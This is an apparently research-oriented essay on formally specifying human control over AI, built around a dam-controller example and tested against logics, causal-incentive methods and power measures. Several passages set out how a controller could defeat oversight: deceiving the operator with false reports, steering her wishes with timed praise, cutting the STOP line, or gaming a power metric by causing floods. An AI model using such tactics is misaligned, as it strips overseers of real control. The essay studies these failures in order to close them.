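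The best rule depends on how bad it is to lose the power to stop, compared with stopping by mistake. If it is k times as bad, the expected harm is 0.001k + 0.271 with one vote, 0.028k + 0.028 with two, and 0.271k + 0.001 with three. One vote is best when k is above 9, two when k is between 1/9 and 9, and three when k is below 1/9. For an AI system whose escape from control might be permanent, k is probably far above 9, which favours letting any one member stop it. At a dam with a rusted crank, where every stop floods the town, k could be below 1/9, but repairing the crank would be better than requiring three votes.

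Losing the ability to pass a STOP order is different from failing to use it. Capturing one member of the two-vote board makes a needed STOP less likely to pass, but the ATL formula stays true, because the two remaining members could still pass it every time.

The weakest assumption here is that members fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that a single message wins over all three members at once, the board loses its power at least 5% of the time under every rule, which is fifty times the best figure in the table. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity's resilience has historically depended on having many parts that don't all fail in the same way. They cite a 2025 estimate that three companies handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If a board's members all ask the same model for advice, the protection they provide is closer to that of one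 member than that of three independent members.

Keeping votes secret makes it harder to pressure members, unless the controller counts the votes. Tabatabaei and Jamroga (2023), in *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*, use ATL to specify that a voter can vote either way without a coercer ever learning which. They also measure the coercer's remaining uncertainty as the logarithm of the number of possibilities left. If the dam's board announces only that STOP passed by the two-vote rule, four patterns of votes are possible, which leaves the controller with 2 bits of uncertainty. If it announces a count of two to one, three patterns are possible and 1.58 bits remain. If it announces three to none, no uncertainty remains. The controller doesn't know how any particular member voted after the count of two to one, so the first two announcements would both satisfy a specification that protects only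 individual votes, even though the second reveals more.

### Plans that nobody can carry out

In basic ATL, every player knows the exact state of the game. Suppose the controller has permanently cut one of the operator's two wires, and her panel doesn't show which. In either case, she can force a shutdown by using the intact wire. Under basic ATL, she therefore counts as able to stop the controller this hour, even though she doesn't know which wire to use.

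The standard fix is to require *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in states that look the same to the player. This is not quite enough, because "always use wire 2" is uniform and works if wire 1 is the dead one. Tabatabaei and Jamroga therefore also require the group's strategy to succeed from every state that at least one of its members considers possible. No choice of wire for the next hour meets this condition.

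Control also depends on memory. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (Zhang, Song and Chen, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of strategy by what agents can observe and whether they can use the past. In the two-wire example, each kind gives a different result, except that memory makes no difference for someone who can already see the fault.

| What the operator sees | Does she remember earlier hours? | Can she force a shutdown? |
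|---|---|---|
| which wire is dead | yes | yes, in one hour |
| which wire is dead | no | yes, in one hour |
| only that the controller is running | yes | yes, within two hours |
| only that the controller is running | no | no |

In the third row, she tries one wire and then the other. In the last row, she does the same thing every hour because the panel looks the same every hour. This could happen in practice if a new operator came on shift each hour and nobody kept a log.

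Uniform strategies also give the right answer in False reports, provided that the formula describes the result the operator wants. Suppose that position 3 keeps the meadow dry when the river is high, while only position 1 fills the ditches without flooding the meadow when the river is low. If the controller sends her the same report in both cases, no single plan works in both. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X good, where "good" means the right flow for the river's height, is true if she knows that height and false given what she actually sees. A formula about shutdown would be true despite the deception, because she can press STOP without knowing anything about the river.

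Under this requirement, a group can lack control that one of its members has alone. Suppose one vote is enough to stop the controller. One member has checked that the line is intact, while a colleague thinks it may be cut. The informed member can force a shutdown alone, but by this definition the two together cannot, because the colleague considers Cut possible and no vote works there. The second member doesn't reduce the board's actual ability to stop the controller, so a verifier should also test the smaller groups within the board.

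Most versions of ATL restrict what the group named in the formula can observe and remember, but give everyone else full information and perfect memory. Zhang, Song and Chen object that this exaggerates what outsiders can do. If the formula is true, the group has the power, but if it is false, the group may have failed only against opponents who know more than any real ones. Their model instead specifies what each agent can observe and remember. For human control, it is prudent to assume that the AI system has full information and memory, since its designers may not know what it can observe, but not to assume the same of an uninformed member of the public outside the group.

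Even when everyone knows the state, a group can fail because its members hold different winning plans. Suppose a shutdown needs two people to turn keys at opposite ends of the dam, and both must choose the same circuit, A or B. The shutdown works if both choose A or both choose B, so ⟨⟨two key-holders⟩⟩X off is true. But if they cannot talk and each picks a circuit at random, they succeed half the time. With three key-holders, the chance falls to a quarter. Requiring uniform strategies does not remove this problem, because "both choose A" is a uniform joint plan even if the two have not agreed on it.

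A phone call would solve the problem, and so would a manual that tells everyone to use circuit A. If there is no manual and the controller runs the phone system, it can take away the group's control in practice without capturing anyone or touching a key. A specification for group control therefore has to protect the members' means of agreeing on a plan as well as the switches.

### Giving the plans names

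ATL says that a plan exists but has no way to refer to it again. *Strategy logic* gives plans names. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ for "there is a strategy x", x for "for every strategy x", and (a, x) for "agent a follows x". For key-holders a and b and a controller c, the ATL formula for shutdown becomes

⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩z(a, x)(b, y)(c, z) F off.

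A shared manual is one strategy that both people follow:

⟨⟨x⟩⟩z(a, x)(b, x)(c, z) F off.

The second formula still establishes only that a suitable manual could exist. A plan for either agent is viable if it works with at least one plan for the other. To detect clashing plans, the verifier can check whether every viable plan for a works with every viable plan for b. Strategy logic can express this check because it can use the same named plan in several combinations. The two-key example fails the check because A works with A and B works with B, but A does not work with B. The simplest test is to put the staff's actual manual into the model as their policy and check that it succeeds against every policy of the controller.

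A named plan should also depend only on what the people following it can observe. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) uses a strategy logic with knowledge and uniform strategies, in which several agents can share a strategy. If only one of two key-holders has a river gauge, the other can't follow a shared instruction such as "circuit A when the river is high". Formulas of strategy logic cannot mention actions directly (*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, 2019), so the model must record in its state that STOP was pressed. The verifier avoided promises about requests that never come in the same way.

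The order of the names also matters. In both formulas above, people choose their plans before the controller's policy z is chosen, so their plans must work against every policy. If z came first, people could choose a different plan for each policy, and the operator with two wires would count as able to stop a controller that can block either one. In full strategy logic, her plan could even depend on what the controller would do in situations that never arise. Mogavero and colleagues identify a fragment, with one goal at a time, in which a plan only needs to depend on what the other strategies prescribe for the course of events so far. Control predicates should put people's plans first and, where possible, stay within that fragment.

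Names also let an agent keep one commitment while adding another. In ATL, each new ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ inside a formula releases her from the plan she was following. Suppose she is following a plan that keeps the town dry, and the formula requires that she can always stop the controller. If the crank is rusted, she can still stop it by abandoning the first plan and letting the town flood. *Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic* (2013) lets an agent adopt a new strategy without dropping the old one, provided the two are compatible. On that reading she cannot stop the controller, which is the right result for Costly stop.

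*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) defines a logic that can express a change in what an agent observes. A verifier could use it to check whether the operator can keep the meadow dry with the reports she actually gets, and whether she could if she saw the river directly. If only the second answer is yes, she lacks information, and a better switch would not help.

### Whether humanity can be a coalition

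All these formulas treat a group as if one mind had chosen its joint plan. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption explicit by supposing that some outside mechanism, which its theory does not cover, lets players reach binding agreements. It also gives each player goals, and a group breaks away from the current arrangement only if its members would gain by doing so.

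Suppose the dam's board represents two towns that fear floods and a farm cooperative that wants the controller to keep irrigating. If STOP needs all three votes, the three together can stop the controller, but the farmers would lose by doing so. If two votes are enough, the towns can act without the farmers, who might then threaten to flood the whole valley, including their own fields, if the towns vote for STOP. Under Gutierrez and colleagues' worst-case definition, the threat counts, so the towns gain nothing by stopping. Under their second definition, it doesn't count, because carrying it out would leave the farmers worse off than before, so they would not do it. The second definition is reasonable for people whose interests are known, but the worst case is the safer assumption for an AI system, since people may not know which outcomes it would consider worse.

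A board that leaves the controller running because its members disagree has not lost control to the AI system. The predicate should therefore test whether the board's decision takes effect, whatever the decision is. With three members and a two-vote rule, there are eight patterns of votes. The verifier sets each pattern by intervention and checks that the controller shuts down after the four with at least two votes for STOP and keeps running after the other four. The members don't have to want the same thing, but they must have a procedure for settling what they will do. The predicate must also require that enough members are free, because setting the votes by intervention hides any influence over how they would really have voted.

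Humanity has no such procedure. Chin and colleagues say that it has "no defined locus of authority" and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. They think a group can set goals without a chain of command, citing the mathematicians who wrote together under the name Nicolas Bourbaki. They add that the development goals set by the United Nations can be said to be humanity's. But a research community can take decades to settle on a goal, while a decision to stop an AI system may have to be made within hours.

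The formula ⟨⟨all people⟩⟩F off is still useful as a minimum requirement. If it is false, people could not stop the AI system even if they cooperated perfectly, and humanity has certainly lost control of it. If it is true, people may still be unable to use their power, like two key-holders who cannot talk to each other. A useful specification also has to name a smaller group that can actually make decisions, and the choice of group is political. Chin and colleagues warn that a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense. A predicate that names only the government would count this as human control, so the specification should also test what citizens can do, such as whether they can remove that government.

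The group has to be larger when the AI system is more widely spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that as AI activity spreads across infrastructure and institutions, effective intervention may require coordinated action. Suppose an AI system runs in ten data centres, and each operator independently has a 0.9 probability of switching off their centre when asked. The chance of success is 35% if all ten have to be off, and 93% if switching off any eight would disable the system. Backup copies can keep a service running during a shutdown, but the same paper points out that extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to interrupt.

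A group's membership can also change, but ATL names a fixed set of players. The people who might need to stop an AI system in thirty years include some who are now children. *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives* (2020) studies groups that last only for a time. A simpler solution for a specification is to name offices instead of individuals, so that "the board" means whoever holds the three seats. The specification must then also protect the rules for filling those seats, because a controller that could choose the next members would not need to win over the current ones.

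## Closing the loophole of manipulated choices

A controller that can't choose who sits on the board may still be able to control what the members decide. Every definition that starts from a human order and examines what follows has this loophole, because an AI system can satisfy it by obeying every order while controlling which orders people give. Bengio and colleagues list this among the dangers of AI manipulation, since it could help AI systems evade oversight in a loss-of-control scenario.

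### What an intervention on the order cuts

The controller's messages affect the operator's beliefs and wishes, which produce her order, and her order moves the gate. The intervention do(order = STOP) cuts the arrows that lead into her order, and manipulation works through those arrows. An obedient controller therefore gets the same result under this intervention whether it informs her, flatters her or lies to her.

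Setting the messages instead of the order does reveal the influence. Suppose that without any messages she would want each gate position on 25% of days. After months of praise for ordering position 2, she wants it on 85% of days and each of the others on 5%. The share of days on which she wants position 2 is therefore 60 percentage points higher under do(praise) than under do(no messages). But showing her a century of flood records might have changed what she wants just as much, so the test measures how much the controller influenced her but not whether that influence was legitimate.

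A verifier could also set her wish and let her choose the order. This works for False reports, where she orders position 2 whatever she wishes for. It doesn't work for Changed wishes, because the controller acted on her wish before the point where the intervention cuts. Cutting further back, at her temperament or upbringing, doesn't help, because those have outside causes too.

### The two cases under every measure

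The operator's empowerment is 2 bits in both cases because it counts ways of choosing orders that she has no reason to use. For example, if she picked positions by rolling a four-sided die, the roll would determine the flow.

Goal-based power depends on a model of how the operator acts given a goal. If the model includes her trust in the false reports, she orders position 2 whichever flow she wants. She then always achieves one goal and never the other three, so her power is 0 bits. If the model wrongly assumes she knows the river's true height, her power is calculated as 2 bits. If she sees through the reports with probability q, the sum over goals is 1 + 3q², so an operator who sees through them half the time has 0.81 bits.

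The 2025 version of this measure distinguishes the chance of success that guides the person's behaviour from the AI system's best estimate of her actual chance. Deception makes the two differ. Heitzig and Potham count only the second, so a deceived operator's false confidence doesn't raise the measure. Their model of behaviour would need changing to cover deception, though, because it has people assume the worst about anything the AI system hasn't committed itself to, and an operator who did that wouldn't believe the system's reports. The assumption gives the system a reason to make commitments but isn't meant to be realistic.

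The same model covers one part of Changed wishes, because it lets a person's rationality vary with her state. Suppose she picks the position that serves her goal 90% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when tired. Her power is 1.70 bits when rested and −0.64 bits when tired, so a controller that brings up the alternatives only when she is tired does so when her score is low. But changing what she wants does not change her score. Heitzig and Potham sum over the goals a person might have and deliberately leave out her actual goals, because real goals change and are hard to identify. An AI system could therefore change the goals of everyone in town without altering anyone's score.

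| Measure or condition | False reports | Changed wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal-based power, with her trust in the model | **0 bits** | 2 bits |
| Policies she can install | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Steering against an opponent, true state known | same as working controls | same as working controls |
| Obedience | met | met |
| Vigilance | fails only if she runs plans that are bad on average | met |
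| Off-switch works in every state | true | true |
| She can force the right flow, given what she sees | **false** | true |

Two rows catch False reports reliably, and both require a correct account of what the operator sees and believes. No row catches Changed wishes. Carey and Everitt note that an AI system might even meet their definition by manipulating a person into being vigilant, as long as its other work outweighs the harm. For example, a controller could frighten the operator with invented disasters until she stopped every doubtful plan.

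### Telling persuasion from manipulation

The table lacks a condition that permits the flood records and forbids the praise. Definitions of manipulation in words are easy to find. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which a person changes her mind only if the evidence survives her own scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as honest argument that leads her to endorse her new beliefs authentically. They add that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence. To apply these definitions, a verifier would need formulas for terms such as "deliberately", "full awareness" and "authentically".

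A rule against false statements would close only half of the loophole, because true statements can also manipulate people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane and tells them about real, recent plane crashes. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, since manipulation need not create false beliefs. By that classification, False reports is deception, and the steering version of Changed wishes is manipulation without deception.

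One formal test accompanies the earlier measure of how many policies a person can install in an AI system. It classifies influence as manipulation if it leads to the same result whatever the person's goal, and as persuasion if the result still varies with her goal. Suppose a shop assistant describes a red pair of shoes and a blue pair to customers. The assistant has persuaded them if those who like red leave with red shoes and those who like blue leave with blue ones, but has manipulated them if they all leave with red shoes whichever color they prefer.

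Under this test, partial manipulation removes only part of the operator's power. Suppose a misleading message makes her order position 2 in half of all hours, whatever she wants, and has no effect in the other half. She always reaches the goal that needs position 2 and reaches each of the other three half the time, so her goal-based power is 0.81 bits. If the message works in only a tenth of hours, her power is 1.78 bits. The test has to measure her success at reaching her goals, not just variation in her orders. If a controller always talked her into ordering the next position up from the one she needed, her orders would still vary with her goals, but she would never reach them.

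Like the goal-based score, the test takes her goal as given. In Changed wishes, if the verifier sets her goal to the flow that position 0 produces, she orders 0 and gets it, so the test finds no manipulation. The result can change if the model includes deeper goals. Suppose she wanted particular positions only as a means to a dry meadow or full ditches. The test detects the manipulation if praise makes her order 2 whichever of these she cares about, but not if the praise has also changed how much she cares about the meadow. Someone has to decide which of her goals are deep enough to hold fixed.

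A useful warning can also fail the test. If the controller truthfully reports that the dam will burst unless she opens the gate fully, she orders position 3 under every ordinary goal, whether she prefers a dry meadow or full ditches. The result may therefore depend on whether the list of possible goals includes wanting the dam to burst, since with that goal she would keep the gate closed and her order would vary again.

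Another difficulty is determining what the operator could have done. The original argument was that persuasion doesn't reduce her influence over the AI system, because she can ignore it if she tries. She might be able to ignore flattery too. If the model includes "ignore all praise and send STOP" among the policies she can carry out, she keeps her full 1 bit of influence over the controller's later policy. If years of praise have left her unable to do this, the policy doesn't belong on the list and she has 0 bits. The formula therefore gives the right answer only after a psychologist has determined whether she can still ignore the praise.

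### Removing the reason to manipulate

Another approach is to design an AI system that gains nothing by influencing the order. The method is called *causal indifference*, and Carey and Everitt trace it to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The system chooses the policy with the highest value of

E[R_N | do(continue)] + E[R_S | do(STOP)].

R_N is the reward for the system's ordinary task, and R_S is a large penalty for failing to shut down. The formula fixes the order as "continue" in one term and as STOP in the other. The system's behaviour can't change the weight of either term, so it gains nothing by making STOP less likely.

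Suppose the controller receives a reward of 10 for running the dam for a day and a penalty of 100 for disobeying STOP. If it sends no message, the operator will send STOP on 20% of days. Praising her subtracts 1 from the controller's reward for the effort and lowers that share to 2%. Sending her a full report on the day's plan subtracts 0.1 and raises the share to 30%. An ordinary controller counts only its expected reward for running.

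| What the controller does | Score for an ordinary controller | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| says nothing | 8 | **10** |
| praises her | 8.8 | 9 |
| reports on the plan in full | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| cuts the STOP line | **10** | −90 |

The ordinary controller cuts the line or, if it can't reach the line, praises her, while the causally indifferent controller does neither. An older method, utility indifference, makes the system plan as if STOP will never come, so the system may start helper programs that ignore STOP. Causal indifference avoids this because the second term makes the system prepare for a STOP order.

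However, the causally indifferent controller also does not report faults in its plan. It has no reason to mislead or inform the operator, and informing her takes effort. Carey and Everitt give this as the method's main weakness. To prove that the method produces a system that people can safely instruct to shut down, they have to assume that people remain vigilant when the system is indifferent.

Indifference to the order also doesn't remove other reasons to manipulate. Carey and Everitt give an example where manipulation earns the system a little extra reward even when the order is held fixed. A causally indifferent system then manipulates the person, who may fail to ask for a shutdown she wants. Her average utility is −¼, whereas shutting the system down would give her 0. The dam would have this problem if the controller earned a bonus for the operator's satisfaction. If praise raised that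 bonus by 2, praise would score 11 instead of 9, which is higher than the score for silence.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea from orders to anything about a person that an AI system shouldn't use as a means to an end. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage through deliberate action, as with political beliefs. The designers divide the model into delicate variables Z and the rest, then score each action a as if Z had developed the way it would have under a default action. If praise could raise the score only by changing the operator's wishes, it doesn't raise it at all, because the calculation uses the wishes she would have had without the praise.

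This approach is attractive because people only have to say which variables are delicate, not rank anyone's wishes. A verifier can also check the causal diagram for an incentive to control a person's wishes. The system can have this incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through those wishes to its reward.

But a system with no reason to change her wishes may change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require delicate variables to be *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on them are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut through any amount of fumbling. People's wishes may not be that stable. If the controller writes short reports because they take less work to produce, and short reports happen to make position 2 look attractive, she ends up wanting 2 even though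 the controller wasn't aiming for that. Proving that a system is stable is an open problem. Beyond a single time step, experiments also can't generally identify the effects that the method needs, so the verifier has to take them from the model.

A control predicate should cover effects as well as incentives for a further reason. If an accident in the controller's design makes an operator want position 2, she has no more say over her wishes than if the controller had an incentive to make her want it.

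### Boundaries around a person

Another approach tries to define a boundary between a person and the world, then forbids AI systems to cross it. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the world at each moment t into four parts: the environment E, a living system's perceptions P, its actions A, and its interior V. P and A together form the boundary. The boundary works as a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables between the interior and the environment such that, once their values are known, neither side gives further information about the other. For example, light from a lamp affects the brain only through the eyes.

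Critch measures how far reality departs from this by *infiltration*:

I(V and A at time t + 1; E at time t | V, A and P at time t),

combined over time by, for instance, taking the average. This is the information about a person's next state that comes from the environment and doesn't pass through her perceptions. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration into a human being.

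Suppose the dam controller tosses a coin each hour to choose between two odourless gases. One makes the operator want position 2 for the next hour, and the other makes her want position 0. If her senses reveal nothing about the gas and nothing else bypasses them, infiltration is 1 bit per hour. This is the right result for a drug, a brain implant or surgery.

False reports and praise reach the operator through her eyes. Once the model includes what she read, the controller's other actions don't help predict her next state, so infiltration is 0 in both test cases. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* similarly objects that it helps little to know that an attacker can get in only through the front door. The commenter adds that people understand their own minds too poorly to rule out such attacks, and that the only responsible defence against a superintelligent environment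 might be to take in nothing for a very long time. Reading no reports would protect the operator from being manipulated by them, but she needs them to run the dam.

The blanket is also imperfect, because viruses, temperature and air pressure all affect people without passing through their perceptions. Infiltration is therefore never exactly 0, and a specification needs a threshold. Bits are a poor unit for measuring infiltration, because a change in the weather may carry many bits into her body without affecting any decision, while a single bit is enough to determine whether she sends STOP.

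Critch's second idea comes closer to addressing manipulation. Two single-celled organisms may open their membranes to exchange DNA. This crosses both boundaries but violates neither if each organism opens according to its own decision rule. For the operator, the test would be whether the controller's influence respects her decision rule. Reading flood records and revising her view fits most descriptions of such a rule. But if the rule completely describes how she responds to what she perceives, it includes "comes to like whatever earns her praise", so steering her with praise fits it too. Ruling out such steering requires a rule for how she ought to decide, or how she would want to decide.

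In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple (davidad) says he wants to formalise prohibitions on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that protecting boundaries would cover much of safety but not all of it. His example of a gap is a patient who consents to an operation, because an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon from cutting the skin. Solving this takes rules for when a boundary may open, and he doesn't see how to fill in their mathematical details. The same problem arises if the operator asks the controller to teach her hydrology, because she wants it to change what she believes.

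Researchers also dispute whether Markov blankets can locate people at all. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Abram Demski argues that the variables in the blanket change as an agent moves, so choosing the right variables requires knowing where the agent is. He has since withdrawn the claim in the title, and his argument shows only that the blanket can't be used to find the agent. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* identifies a persistent confusion between the blanket as a tool for inference within a model and the blanket as a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Someone writing a specification for the dam can avoid this confusion by declaring which variables belong to the operator. The blanket is then a modelling choice that people can inspect and criticise, rather than a finding about where her physical boundary lies.

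### Penalising drift in people's values

The most direct attempt to cover Changed wishes adds a penalty for altering what people value. It begins with a measure of power that differs from the earlier ones. Let v and v′ be two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed list, with simpler values more likely. In a situation x, which includes the AI system's policy, a person's power is the average of

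v(d) − v(d′).

The outcome is d when she acts on the values v, and d′ when she acts on the values v′. In both cases, the AI system sees a person whose values are v′. The formula measures how much better the outcome is, by the standard of v, when she acts on v than when she acts on v′.

At the dam, suppose there are four equally likely sets of values, each of which gives 1 to a different flow and 0 to the rest. With working controls, acting on v always gets her the flow that v favours, and acting on v′ gets it a quarter of the time, so her power is 1 − ¼ = ¾. With the line cut, both terms are ¼ and her power is 0. Her power is also 0 in Right guess, where the controller reads her values directly and delivers what v′ favours in both terms, so her action makes no difference.

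The full score for a policy π compares it with a policy π₀ on which the AI system does nothing:

(power under π − power under π₀) × sim(values under π, values under π₀).

The last factor is 1 if people's actual values are distributed the same way under both policies, and 0 if the distributions don't overlap. One critic objected that an AI system might make people order pizza because it is easiest to provide, without changing their values. The reply was that power would then be 0, because their orders would no longer depend on what they valued. The same calculation gives 0 for False reports. The critic accepted this for a single order but asked whether the formula could handle someone who assigns a task and later wants to stop it, and nobody has shown that it can.

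For Changed wishes, power stays at ¾ because v comes from the fixed list, not the operator's actual values. The last factor is supposed to lower the score. The formula doesn't specify how to measure similarity, but one simple way is to add up the overlap between the two distributions. Treat her wishes for positions as her values, and suppose nobody can move the gate when the controller does nothing. With no controller, she wants each of the four positions 25% of the time. After the praise, she wants one position 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. The overlap is 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40, so the steering controller scores ¾ × 0.40 = 0.30, compared with 0.75 for one that leaves her wishes alone.

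A controller that shows her the flood records also scores 0.30 if the records change her mind by the same amount. The formula's inventor acknowledged this flaw from the start, giving the example of an AI system that discusses the history of philosophy with someone. At worst, the penalty could lead a system to make people forget what they had learned from it.

The penalty also discourages the controller from protecting her. Suppose that, without the controller, misleading advertisements would have persuaded her to want position 2 on 60% of days and each of the other positions on about 13%. If the controller blocks the advertisements at her request, she still wants each position on 25% of days, and the overlap with the baseline is 0.65. If it lets them through and adds its own praise, so that she wants position 2 on 85% of days, the overlap is 0.75 and the penalty is smaller.

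One proposed repair compares her values with what they would be if the AI system did nothing for just a moment. The penalty for blocking the campaign would then be small, since a minute's inactivity hardly affects what she wants. But the penalty for slow steering would also be small. A controller that raised her preference for position 2 by one percentage point an hour would take it from 25% to 85% in 60 hours, with an overlap of 0.99 at every step.

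The formula's inventor later found a worse error in the measure of power and abandoned the measure. It subtracts v(d′), so an AI system can raise the score by making d′ terrible. In the subtracted term, the person always acts on the values she has, while in the other term her action and her values usually differ. A system that can see both her action and her values could therefore raise the score by obeying her whenever they differ and causing a disaster whenever they match.

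Suppose the dam controller can cause a flood worth −100 on every set of values, and does so only when her action matches her values. In the first term, the action matches her values a quarter of the time, so the average is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−100) = −24.25. In the subtracted term, her action always matches her values, so the average is −100. Her "power" is therefore −24.25 + 100 = 75.75, about a hundred times the score of an obedient controller. People mostly act on their values, so this controller would flood the valley almost every time she gave an order.

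Dropping the subtracted term removes the reward for disasters, but a system that received an unclear order might then serve whatever values are typical, perhaps by gathering power until the order became clear. Another repair changes the subtracted term so that the AI system sees an unrelated third set of values. This works in the dam example, where the flooding controller's score falls to about 0.56, below the obedient controller's 0.75. The inventor thought this repair complicated the formula without clearly capturing what power is, and recommended keeping the whole formalism only as a cautionary tale. None of the researchers who read the original proposal seem to have noticed the error, which is a reason to test every control predicate on policies designed to exploit it.

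### Four choices in any definition

These repairs fail in different cases because they rely on different parts of the ordinary idea of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues identify four. An AI system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increased its reward in training. It has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about the influence. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The influence causes *harm* if it leaves them worse off. Requiring any of these in a definition has drawbacks, and so does omitting it.

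| Part | Cases a definition misses if it requires this | Cases it wrongly includes if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | flattery that the controller copied from its training text and gains nothing by | few, if the definition concerns effects on people |
| Intent | steering that nobody can show to be planned | a misleading remark made once, at random, while the controller was still learning |
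| Covertness | pressure that the operator notices but can't resist | open arguments that she considers and accepts |
| Harm | steering that happens to leave the town no worse off | lessons from a tutor she asked for |

Incentive is the easiest element to leave out of a control predicate. Carroll and colleagues note that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, since a system can manipulate people by imitation and can fail to act on an incentive it has. They still expect much manipulation in practice to come from incentives in training, so designers should remove them. Intent is also a poor requirement for a verifier, because there is no agreed way to measure it. A predicate without an intent requirement will sometimes flag accidents, which is tolerable for deciding whether the operator is in control but less so for assigning blame.

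The definition of manipulation probably has to keep covertness. If a person knows about the influence and accepts it, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion, and if she knows and doesn't accept it, they call it coercion. A control predicate should also exclude coercion, but with a separate condition. It is hard to specify what she must know for the influence not to be covert. She could be unaware of how the controller chooses its reports, how its makers trained it, or that there is a controller at all. Asking her doesn't settle this, because people misjudge such systems and the question itself can prompt a "yes".

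A control predicate should not include harm as a condition, for the same reason that the operator counts as overruled even when overruling her was right. The drawback is that without a harm condition, some proposals treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would wrongly include a system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, because the system's whole purpose is to change what pupils believe.

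A workable condition can combine covertness and acceptance. The verifier intervenes on what the operator knows, giving her an accurate account of how the controller chose its messages, and checks whether she would still want the same thing. She might well change her mind if she learned that the controller praised her only when she ordered 2. If she learned that it showed her the flood records because they favoured position 2, she would probably want to see any records it had left out. The influence passes the test if those didn't change her view either. This is close to requiring that persuasion survive a person's own scrutiny, and it permits true warnings and lessons she asked for.

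The verifier would need a model of how the operator reacts to disclosure, which is at least as hard to build as a model of her trust in the dial. The condition also fails if the controller has changed her so much that she no longer minds. An operator who has come to think the controller always knows best may hear the full account and still approve.

### Whose values are the baseline

If the operator's approval after the change can't be trusted, the specification has to compare her with some other version of herself. One candidate is the operator as she was before the controller was introduced. But people change without any AI system, often for the better, and this standard would count a change in her wishes as damage even if it came from growing wiser.

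Another option is to use the operator as she would have become without the controller. Carroll and colleagues call the changes people would undergo without the system *natural shifts*, and find that value judgements are hidden in them. The absence of a news recommender could mean random articles, articles in order of publication, a competitor's system or no news site at all, and each would change the reader differently. At the dam, the controller's absence could mean older software, a human assistant or an operator working alone. The natural shift might also make people more polarised, in which case it is unclear why an AI system should be held to it.

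A third baseline is what the operator would want if the controller followed an honest and helpful reference policy, like the one used as the baseline for lost options. This permits learning, but it can miss manipulation that leads her to the same wishes as honesty would. Suppose honest reports would have led her to want position 2 on 85% of days, and praise leads her to want it equally often. The two distributions are identical, so a measure of drift shows no difference. The same problem arose in Right guess, with the gate in place of her wishes. Comparing her final wishes cannot detect the manipulation, so the specification must also restrict how the controller influences her.

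The operator could also choose the baseline herself. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, for example how much time they would like to spend on a social network next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. An operator might agree to any influence from river data and none from praise. Asking in advance helps because the controller hasn't yet had a chance to influence her. Some value judgements remain, because there may be requests that nobody should grant, and because she may later have good reasons to reject the rules she chose.

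Choosing a baseline therefore requires a moral judgement, but a narrower one than deciding what people ought to want. The town only has to decide which ways of bringing the operator to want position 2 are acceptable. It might let the controller show her complete records and answer her questions, but not show her selective records or time praise to her moods. People who disagree about the right position for the gate could still agree on many of these rules. They should settle the rules before the controller starts talking to the operator, and the controller should have no part in drafting them.

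## Choosing between states, whole histories and sets of histories

Rules about how the controller may influence the operator concern a whole course of events, so a verifier can't check them by looking at a single moment. For each part of a control predicate, whoever writes the specification has to choose whether the condition applies to one state, one trace, or the set of all traces that a system can produce. If they choose the wrong kind, a system that leaves people with no control may satisfy the specification.

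### Three kinds of condition

"The reservoir is below 10" is a condition on a state, while "an hour after each order, the gate is where the operator ordered it" is a condition on a trace. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *trace property* as a set of acceptable traces. A system has the property if all its traces are in the set. One of the paper's examples is a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Anyone with a complete trace can tell whether it breaks this rule without knowing what else the program might have done.

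A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which systems are acceptable, rather than which traces, so the verifier has to judge all of a system's traces together. Clarkson and Schneider use response times as an example. A limit of one second on the average response time within each run is a trace property, but the same limit on the average over all runs is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on the other runs. For example, a run that averages 3 seconds is acceptable alongside nine equally long runs that average half a second, since the overall average is 0.75 seconds.

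Their main examples come from computer security. *Noninterference* requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. If we treat the operator as the user with secrets and the gate's position as what everyone else sees, the dam with the cut line satisfies noninterference, because deleting all her orders would leave the gate where it was. Noninterference protects secrets, but the operator can control the gate only if it fails. Its failure isn't enough for control, because her orders might move the gate in ways she can't predict.

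### Why no trace property captures having options

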